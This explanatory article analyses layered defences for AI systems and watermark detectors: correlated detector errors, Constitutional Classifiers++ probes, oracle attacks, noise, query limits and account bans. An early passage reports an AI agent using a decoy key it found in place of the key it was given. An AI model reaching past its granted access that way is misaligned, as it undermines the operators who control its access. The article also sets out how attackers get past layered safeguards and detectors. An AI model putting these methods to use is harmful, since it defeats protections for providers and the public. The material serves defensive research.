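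Software can do this quickly enough to stop an AI agent. In a cloud test, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's request for protected records 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy, even though the attacker had a valid key. Another client on the same system completed all 100 of its requests.

An automatic response also quickly blocks legitimate users who trigger it by mistake. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy key it found instead, and lost its access. The old assumption that honest users never touch a decoy may therefore fail when the user is an AI agent. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are limited and easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

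The intruder may also return under another identity. If the system cuts off access as soon as someone opens a decoy file, the returning intruder knows to skip that file. Waiting until the intruder has opened four more files hides which of the five was the decoy, but may expose four real files. Replacing the decoys after every alarm avoids this tradeoff because what the intruder learned is out of date, just as a fresh canary defeats guessing one byte at a time.

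## Do several detectors cost an attacker more than one?

Evading several detectors usually takes an attacker more effort than evading one, but often far less than you would expect from their separate miss rates. The extra effort depends on whether the detectors miss the same attacks and whether the attacker can tell which one flagged an attempt.

### The best case and the worst

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an input if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, the second detector misses 10% of the attacks that got past the first, so the pair misses 1%. If both detectors miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%.

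Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p1 and p2 and a correlation of ρ between the errors,

joint misses = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

For the two 10% detectors this comes to 1% + 9%·ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 means that the pair misses 5.5%.

The gap between the best and worst cases widens as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, and one time in ten if the failures always coincide. *SAGE* (2026) derives a related floor on the share of attacks that get through, set by the failures all layers share. If 2% of attacks exploit a weakness common to every layer, at least 2% get through, however good each layer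 is otherwise.

A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent inputs, independently of the other, the pair flags 1.99%. Blocking an input only when both detectors flag it would cut false alarms to 0.01%, but the pair would then miss 19% of attacks.

A designer who can accept a 2% false positive rate can also lower the first detector's threshold, which is cheaper than adding a second detector. If the scores of innocent and harmful inputs follow bell curves of equal width, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% reduces the share of attacks missed from 10% to about 6%. Adding a second detector with the original error rates would miss fewer attacks than this only if the correlation between the two detectors' misses is below about 0.56.

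### When costs add and when they multiply

Miss rates are measured on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive adversary keeps trying. Suppose each of two layers lets through, on average, one in 1,000 random changes to an input.

If the attacker can tell which layer flagged an input, they can vary one part of the input until the first layer stops flagging it, keep that part, and then vary another part until the second layer stops too. This takes about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 tries, provided that changes aimed at the second layer don't undo the success against the first.

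If every refusal looks the same, an attacker can't tell when a try has passed one of the two layers, so they can't build on that partial success. They need a single try that passes both. If each layer lets through one random try in 1,000, this takes about a million tries on average, assuming that passing one layer doesn't make passing the other more likely and that nothing else reveals a partial success. An attacker who can practise on a copy of each layer needs only about 2,000 tries, hardly any of them on the real system.

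The million is very sensitive to correlation. Applying the same formula to the chance of getting past both layers gives:

| Correlation between passing one layer and passing the other | Average tries when all refusals look the same |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 would raise the joint miss rate of the two detectors with 10% miss rates only from 1% to 1.9%. Here the same correlation cuts the attacker's work by 99%, because when success against each layer is rare, independent successes would almost never coincide, and the correlation accounts for nearly all the joint successes.

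A design flaw in home Wi-Fi routers once let attackers guess the two halves of a PIN separately, so the guesses needed for each half added instead of multiplying. A device could join the network with an eight-digit PIN, and CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) reported that the design let an attacker know when the first half was correct. According to AusCERT (2012), there were 10 million possible PINs, since the last digit only checks the others. Testing the halves separately takes at most 11,000 guesses, 10,000 for the first half and 1,000 for the second. Many routers also had no proper lockout after repeated failures.

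### Hiding which layer refused

Layered AI safeguards can reveal the same kind of information. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that conventional attacks on a set of layered safeguards never succeeded, but an attack designed for layered safeguards succeeded on 71% of dangerous requests when the attacker could see which layer had refused.

They recommend that a system not reveal which layer blocked a request. Every refusal should have the same format and take the same time, because a refusal that arrives before the model could have written anything can reveal that an input filter blocked the request. They also advise companies to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from publicly available ones, which makes it harder for attackers to practise on the public models. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues software weaknesses,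 gives similar advice for error messages in general. The message should not reveal how the program detected the error, and any details should go in a log that attackers can't read.

This advice takes little work to implement, but chatbots that show replies as they write them can't follow it completely, because a reply that breaks off midway suggests that the output classifier stopped it. The company can avoid this by holding each reply until the check is complete, but then every user has to wait.

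### Weak detectors in combination

Researchers tested combined defences on image classifiers well before chatbots had layered safeguards. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of manipulated images that nobody had designed to work together, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and the detectors, so they measured the difficulty of an attack by how much the attacker had to change each image.

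On small colour photographs, fooling the unprotected classifier took an average change of 0.11, measured as a distance over all the pixels. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more, but people still couldn't see the change.

Images made to fool either of two detectors also got past the third 92–96% of the time, but images made to fool the third got past the other two only 18–21% of the time. An attacker could target one of the first two and usually fool the third as well, so the third was nearly redundant.

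Detectors designed to work together did little better. One such defence, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's answers for the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a blurred copy. Its designers expected the two copies to catch different kinds of manipulation. On pictures of handwritten digits, beating the combination took 23% more change than beating colour reduction alone. On the colour photographs, beating the combination took less change (0.60) than beating colour reduction alone (0.95). The two searches had slightly different goals, so this doesn't prove that the combination was weaker, but it clearly didn't make the attack several times harder.

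### Why different detectors miss the same things

Building detectors independently doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. AI-written programs also share errors. In a study of 12 models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. The same review cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

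*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for the checks that developers place between an AI agent and its tools, where one bad command can delete a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of the proposed action, and the others were language models judging the action. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

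| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would miss as much. The two judges count as 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge count as 2.1. Combining different kinds of checks helped much more than choosing judges from different companies, which barely helped. Pairs that included a judge from a third company still count as only about 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

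A detector's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it improved the combined system. When Yang added a set of patterns for cloud services to the rules, they missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions. But the new rules still missed every action that both the old rules and a group of three judges had missed, so the combined system was no safer.

Some of the overlap between judges comes from cases that are hard for every judge. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is defined, so we can't tell from the data how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models themselves.

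The rules' apparent independence rests on only seven joint misses, too few to establish it firmly. It was also measured on prepared examples, not against an attacker who adapts. Someone who knows the rules can phrase an action so that none of them matches, which leaves the judge as the only check. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for.

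### Layers under adaptive attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to each one. They put the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected language model from 2023. The strongest was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify requests and replies. The others included filters for unusual text, probes that read the protected model's internal activity, and a method that takes a vote over slightly altered copies of the request.

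The guard model cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no detectable difference on their own. With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded for the researchers to tell whether the other safeguards added anything, so they also attacked the stack without it.

| Defence without the guard model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
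| All six, as predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The six layers together beat the best single layer, but by less than half the margin predicted from the separate tests. None of the four pairs the researchers assembled and attacked outperformed its stronger member.

The assembled system refused more harmless requests than separate tests of its seven safeguards had suggested. In those tests, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some layers change the request or the model's instructions, which can trigger refusals that neither the layer nor the model would produce alone. Adding up separately measured error rates can therefore make a layered system look safer and less intrusive than it is.

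In the same study, two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had failures that were clearly more correlated than that. Much of what looks like a shared weakness between detectors may therefore reflect that some requests are easier to get past the model than others.

A layer's strength also depended on the attack. A second kind of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, using a thirtieth of the search budget. These tests used old, small models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough as one of the field's main unanswered questions.

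### Diversity by design in Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes Anthropic's second generation of classifiers, which combines two checks. One monitors the conversation, and the other monitors the activity inside the model that is answering.

The internal check is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds them up, much as a correlation detector does with pixels. It draws on every layer and gives a new score as each token appears. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

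The probe screens all traffic against a deliberately low threshold. In a month-long trial on real conversations, it passed about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, a language model that reads each reply together with its request. The system then combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any conversation with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, so the system blocks a conversation that the classifier alone would have allowed. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the conversation continues.

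Unlike a system in which either alarm alone blocks, this one lets either detector override the other, which keeps false refusals down. In the trial, it would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the conversations that the probe had passed on. But the second classifier checks only what the probe passes on, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough gets past the whole system. The low threshold is meant to make that difficult.

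To find out what the combination added, the researchers replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the separate classifier. The two together did substantially better than either alone, and also beat a pair of separate classifiers that took more compute to run.

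The likely reason is that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This fits Yang's finding that adding a different way of checking helps more than adding another detector of the same kind. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well.

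Replayed attacks can't show how well the probe works against someone who is trying to fool it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activity is much harder to manipulate than its output. However, Alotaibi and Ahmed's best probe, which was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, blocked none of the requests that an attacker had optimised against it on Vicuna. That attacker could check the probe's decision on every candidate, whereas a user of Anthropic's system sees only the combined result, so hiding the separate decisions may help protect the probe.

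Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack four successive designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
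| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the final system's compute at about 1% of that needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The final system's refusal rate is also far below the 0.38% reported for the first system, though slightly above those of the two intermediate designs.

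The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, the last would do at least this well by luck about 15% of the time. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence of an improvement over that design. The designs also guarded different models, and the researchers replaced half of the forbidden questions partway through.

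Nobody in the paid programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two designs. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. People attacked the final design for an estimated 1,736 hours, but they made 198,000 attempts, less than a third of the number UK AISI used in its automated search against Anthropic's classifiers in November 2025.

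### Does metadata make a watermark harder to defeat?

The European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content calls for several layers of marking. A natural pair is a watermark in the picture and signed metadata, which records the picture's origin in the same file. The two work very differently, which suggests that their errors are independent, but whether they are in practice depends on who is damaging the marks.

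Combining metadata with a watermark is useful against accidental damage. Suppose ordinary sharing strips the metadata from 60% of pictures and ruins the watermark in 5%. If these losses are independent, only 3% of pictures lose both. The benefit shrinks if the websites that discard metadata also compress pictures heavily, because the two losses then tend to happen together.

Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin can delete its metadata in one step, without making any queries or changing the picture. The metadata's miss rate against this attacker is therefore 100%, so the metadata and watermark together miss exactly as often as the watermark alone. The effort needed to defeat both layers is the sum of the effort for each, but the metadata adds almost none. Using the watermark to look up a stored copy of the metadata doesn't change this, since the lookup fails whenever the watermark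 does.

Metadata helps more against forgery. A forger can sometimes copy a genuine watermark onto another picture, but can't produce a valid signature for that picture without the signer's secret key. A checker that required both marks before naming a picture's source would force the forger to defeat the signature too. Requiring both would be a poor test of whether a picture came from AI, because anyone could make an AI picture fail by deleting its metadata. A checker could accept either mark as a sign of AI origin and require both before naming the company responsible.

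Both layers also miss every picture from a generator that adds neither mark, so using both catches no more of these pictures than using one.

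## Does limiting or recording queries raise the attacker's cost?

Daily limits can stretch an attack from hours to decades, but an attacker with a thousand accounts avoids most of that delay. Records of past queries can help a company find those accounts. Making the answers less reliable usually multiplies the attacker's work by a fixed factor, but honest users also get less reliable answers.

### Free detectors that anyone can query

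The European Union wants people to be able to check whether a picture or recording came from AI, but attackers can also use a public detector as an oracle. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the EU's legal duty to mark AI-generated content and make the marks detectable. Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the AI providers that have signed.

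Signatories must offer a free detector for every kind of mark they use, and must open it to the general public if the public may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups get free access with no cap on queries.

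The Code also encourages rate limits and requires companies to secure access wherever uncontrolled use of a detector could compromise the mark. But a company may also comply by publishing its detector as software, and the Code encourages work on detectors that people can run on their own computers. The company can't enforce a daily limit on a downloaded detector or record the queries. At 1,000 checks a second, an attacker would need only 11 minutes to make 660,000 queries, the number UK AISI used against Anthropic's refusal classifiers. Publishing a detector is therefore suitable only if the mark stays hard to remove when the attacker has the detector, a property that Christ and colleagues' code is designed to provide.

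Detailed results create a similar conflict. Where possible, companies must tell users whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or some other technique. Honest users need this to judge how far to trust a result, but it also shows an attacker which mark is still intact. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest showing detailed results only to some groups of users, though their concern is that the details might confuse the public.

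### Open for pictures, restricted for text

In June 2026, Google still limited its SynthID Detector to active journalists and verification professionals and asked them to apply from a corporate email address, according to its *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*. The version Google opened to everyone in October checks images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

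Google still requires SynthID Detector users to sign in, limits their daily use and bans bulk checks by software in its terms, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). The detector returns "detected" or "not detected". For video and audio it also flags the segments that carry the mark, which gives users more than one yes or no per upload. Google's Gemini app offers similar checks, with a quota of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours (Google, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*).

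According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can use a free checker to read the signed metadata in files that Claude produces, but the detector for Claude's text watermark is in private preview. Regulators, news organisations, independent researchers and similar groups can apply to use the detector, as can selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

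The Code allows companies to restrict text detectors because text watermarks are less reliable and their results could mislead people. Neither the Code nor Anthropic presents the restriction as a defence against attackers, and it may not be a strong one. In Milis and colleagues' rephrasing test on a different text watermark, blocking access to the detector would have preserved the watermark in only about 11 of 100 texts, because the attack usually worked without feedback from the detector.

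Access to the detector can matter much more for pictures than for text. In the BOWS contest, the detector's answers let Westfeld remove the watermark from pictures with far smaller changes than random noise required. The detector that is open to everyone therefore covers pictures, where yes-or-no answers have helped attackers most, while the restricted one covers text. Those experiments used other watermarks, however, so SynthID or Claude's mark might behave differently.

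### Answers that are sometimes wrong

A company that has to answer everyone can make its answers less informative. In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998) calculated that a public detector can reveal up to one bit about the watermark per query. They proposed reducing this "by orders of magnitude" by randomizing the detector's decisions near the threshold, so that a borderline image sometimes gets a yes and sometimes a no.

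Noise that affects every answer equally hinders the attacker much less. If the detector reverses a quarter of its answers at random, each answer carries at most 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.19 bits, where h is the binary entropy function. The minimum number of queries therefore rises by a factor of 5.3, for example from 100,000 perfectly informative answers to about 530,000 noisy ones.

Blurring answers near the threshold can do better because attackers learn most from tiny changes there. An attacker might have an image that scores 50 and want to know whether a small edit raises or lowers the score by one point. With a sharp threshold at 50, one answer is enough to tell. If the detector's chance of answering yes instead rises steadily from 0% at a score of 0 to 100% at a score of 100, the chance after the edit is either 51% or 49%. Each answer then carries about 0.0003 bits, so the attacker needs about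 3,500 answers to gain one bit.

The attacker can recover much of this loss with larger edits. If an edit moves the score by ten points, the chance of a yes is 60% or 40%, and the attacker needs about 34 answers to learn one bit. A one-point edit would take about 100 times as many.

If the detector draws new noise for every query, the attacker can also average the noise away by submitting the same image repeatedly and taking the majority answer. When the noise reverses a quarter of the answers, the majority of 19 answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. This takes more queries than the theoretical minimum, but it requires no special skill.

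To stop this, the detector could calculate its noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same answer. But an attacker could submit copies with invisible differences, each of which would get its own noise, and average the answers. The detector could give similar copies the same noise, but then the noise would be part of a fixed, bumpier decision boundary, which an attacker can explore like any other.

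Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about earlier defences in *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*. Attackers can average out a random boundary, and they can get around a jagged one by following its envelope, the smoother surface that encloses it. Complicated boundaries also usually make the detector less accurate.

Honest users cope badly with noise because they usually ask only once. If 100 of 1,000 uploaded pictures carry a mark and the detector reverses a quarter of its answers, it returns yes for 75 marked pictures and 225 unmarked ones, so three out of four yes answers are wrong. Adding noise only near the threshold leaves clear cases unaffected, but the noisy range has to stay well above the scores of ordinary unmarked pictures. If even 1% of those pictures got a yes, the false positive rate would be 10,000 times the one in a million that Gesny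 and Giboulot allowed.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Some services can't hide their scores because customers need them, but they can distort the scores slightly to steer an attacker in the wrong direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) studied one such defence, called AAA, which leaves the classifier's label unchanged and alters only the margin. The margin is the current label's score minus the score of its closest rival, and an attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero.

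The first version of AAA divided the margin into intervals of length τ and reversed the direction within each one. A true margin of L appeared as

2·⌊L/τ⌋·τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 10, a true margin of 18 appears as 12, and a true margin of 16 appears as 14. An attacker who gets from 18 to 16 has made progress, but the displayed margin has risen, so an ordinary search discards the change.

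An attacker who knows how AAA works can look for higher displayed margins instead. After reviewers pointed this out, AAA's designers switched to a curve that rises in some places and falls in others. Fu and colleagues weakened that version with a search that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. The classifier's accuracy was 61.7% against the ordinary search and 41.5% against the new one.

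One proposed defence makes the margin shown to the attacker jump between two branches. A better attack lowers the margin on one branch and raises it on the other, so the attacker can't tell from the margin whether an attack is improving. In tests on ImageNet photographs, the defence outperformed earlier defences of this type, even against the adaptive attacks the researchers tried.

Distorting the scores doesn't affect an attacker who uses only the labels, which the defence never changes. At best, it forces other attackers back to label-only methods. That can still be a large gain for the defender, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with hidden scores showed. A service whose customers don't need scores can get the same benefit by leaving them out.

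### Recognising an attack from its queries

A company can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries. Barni and colleagues proposed "smart detectors" that do this, and found that a few queries were enough to detect an attack. The ordinary detector works as before, while a second detector, called a metadetector, examines batches of queries. If the metadetector finds signs of an attack, the system can block the user or switch to a more complicated detection rule.

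Metadetectors can use two main clues. Attackers send many queries close to the decision boundary, and nearly all of these attacks include line searches, whose queries lie along a straight line between two inputs. For example, an attacker might run a binary search between a marked picture and an unrelated unmarked one by submitting blends of the two. Two unrelated pictures have a correlation of about zero, but a 50/50 blend and a 75/25 blend of them have a correlation of about 0.89 if the originals have similar contrast.

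An attacker who expects a metadetector can hide the blends among dummy queries, which are unrelated pictures like those an honest user might send. Tondi and colleagues designed metadetectors that look for aligned queries within a larger batch. They report reliable detection even when very few of the queries belong to the attack. Dummies also count towards the attacker's daily limit, and adding nine for every useful query makes the attack ten times as long.

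The theory assumes that honest users send unrelated pictures, which may not be true for a public detector. When a suspicious photograph spreads online, thousands of people may check cropped and compressed copies of it. These copies resemble one another, and some may lie near the boundary because compression has weakened the mark, so a metadetector could wrongly flag the queries as an attack.

Even a low false alarm rate would affect many people. Rijo cites a figure from Google of one million verification requests a day. If each honest user sent ten, there would be 100,000 batches a day, and a metadetector that wrongly flagged one batch in 1,000 would flag about 100 honest users every day.

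Blocking a suspected attacker immediately shows them which query patterns trigger the metadetector. They can then experiment until a pattern gets through, so the metadetector becomes another oracle. Like a silent tripwire, a delayed or silent response reveals less because it is harder for the attacker to tell which pattern triggered it.

Researchers have built similar "stateful" defences, which remember earlier queries, for image classifiers. Attackers tend to submit long series of almost identical images, so one of these defences, Blacklight, stores a compact fingerprint of each image and flags new images whose fingerprints match stored ones too closely. Fingerprints make this practical at scale, because a million daily uploads would otherwise require about 500 billion pairwise comparisons.

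An attacker can respond by making queries less alike, using larger steps or adding changes that the classifier ignores. Larger steps locate the boundary less precisely, so the attack may need more queries or do more visible damage. Fu and colleagues point out that stateful defences force attackers to use fewer queries, even if each one takes longer to plan.

Stateful defences must store information about past queries, which conflicts with users' privacy. Under the Code, companies may not keep copies of uploaded files after the check, but they may keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse, such as traffic logs and possibly file fingerprints. Rijo reports that Google's portal deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. Such a record could reveal 5,000 similar uploads in one afternoon, but an attacker who sent ten a day would never have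 more than ten on record.

### How much time a daily limit buys

A limit on queries works even if the company can't recognise an attack. For an attack that takes 660,000 queries, the minimum time depends on the limit and the number of accounts:

| Queries per account per day | With one account | With 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181 years | 66 days |
| 100 | 18 years | 6.6 days |
| 1,000 | 1.8 years | 16 hours |
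| 5,000 | 132 days | 3.2 hours |

The first row matches the Gemini app's quota for images, and the last matches the highest limit in the BOWS contest. With one account, even a limit of 1,000 queries a day would delay the attack for almost two years. With 1,000 accounts, only the strictest limit would delay it for more than a week.

These times apply only if the attacker can send many queries at once. If each query depends on the previous answer and takes one second, 660,000 queries take at least 7.6 days, however many accounts the attacker has. A delay of ten seconds per answer would raise this to 76 days and would hardly bother someone checking a single photograph. But the delay wouldn't slow an attack that can run its queries in parallel, such as Lee and Chang's batched attack.

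A strict query limit is also far more effective when the watermark already forces the attacker into a long search. An attacker with 1,000 accounts, each limited to ten queries a day, would need no more than a day for the 2,000 queries that Gesny and Giboulot allowed, and ten days for Westfeld's 100,000. The 268 million queries that Lee and Chang estimate for learning a secret rotation would take 73 years.

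Noise and limits reinforce each other, because noise multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs and the limit makes the attacker wait for each extra one. Reversing a quarter of the answers would extend the 66 days in the table to almost a year. But the noise would harm honest users as much as it would without a limit, so a stricter limit is usually the better choice.

The groups with unlimited access are a weak point, because an attacker who steals a researcher's account, or gets one under false pretences, faces no limit. The Code rules out caps on these groups' queries, but a company can still verify who they are and watch for unusual patterns.

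The Code also requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by letting shared tools pass queries to the right detector. If several tools pass queries to the same detector and each has its own quota, a user can use all of the quotas. To prevent this, the detector's owner would have to count each person's queries across all the tools.

### Bans and networks of accounts

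It is easier to ban people who attack refusal classifiers than people who attack watermark detectors, because most people rarely trigger a refusal classifier. If the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests will have one blocked on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more blocks is about one in nine million. An attacker who triggers the classifier half the time reaches ten blocks after about 20 queries.

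Closing accounts after ten blocks instead of 100 would raise the number of accounts needed for an attack like UK AISI's from 3,300 to about 33,000. At a dollar each, the accounts would cost about 100 times as much as the queries. But mistaken blocks aren't independent, and a toxicologist whose ordinary questions resemble forbidden ones might reach ten within a week, so the company would need a way to review and reverse bans.

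Neither answer from a watermark detector is suspicious in itself. A journalist checking a set of AI-generated pictures may get "detected" 50 times in a row. Any ban therefore has to depend on the pattern of queries, so it can be no more accurate than the metadetector that classifies those patterns.

An attacker with many accounts can make each one look ordinary. At ten queries a day each, 1,000 accounts send 10,000 queries, about 1% of the daily requests that Google reports. The company is more likely to notice the attack if it examines all the accounts together, because many will submit versions of the same few pictures. Tondi and colleagues note that finding one attacker among many honest users is mathematically the same problem as finding attack queries among dummies. But attack queries make up a much smaller share of the pooled traffic, which makes them harder to find.

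The company can also look for accounts that share payment details or network addresses, or that were opened at about the same time. An attacker who avoids these links has to spend more on each account.

Spreading the queries over time helps the attacker hide, but it gives up the speed gained from the extra accounts. If the company keeps fingerprints for 24 hours, 1,000 accounts at ten queries a day leave 10,000 related uploads on record at any time. To leave only ten, the attacker would have to send ten queries a day across all the accounts combined, and the attack would again take 181 years.
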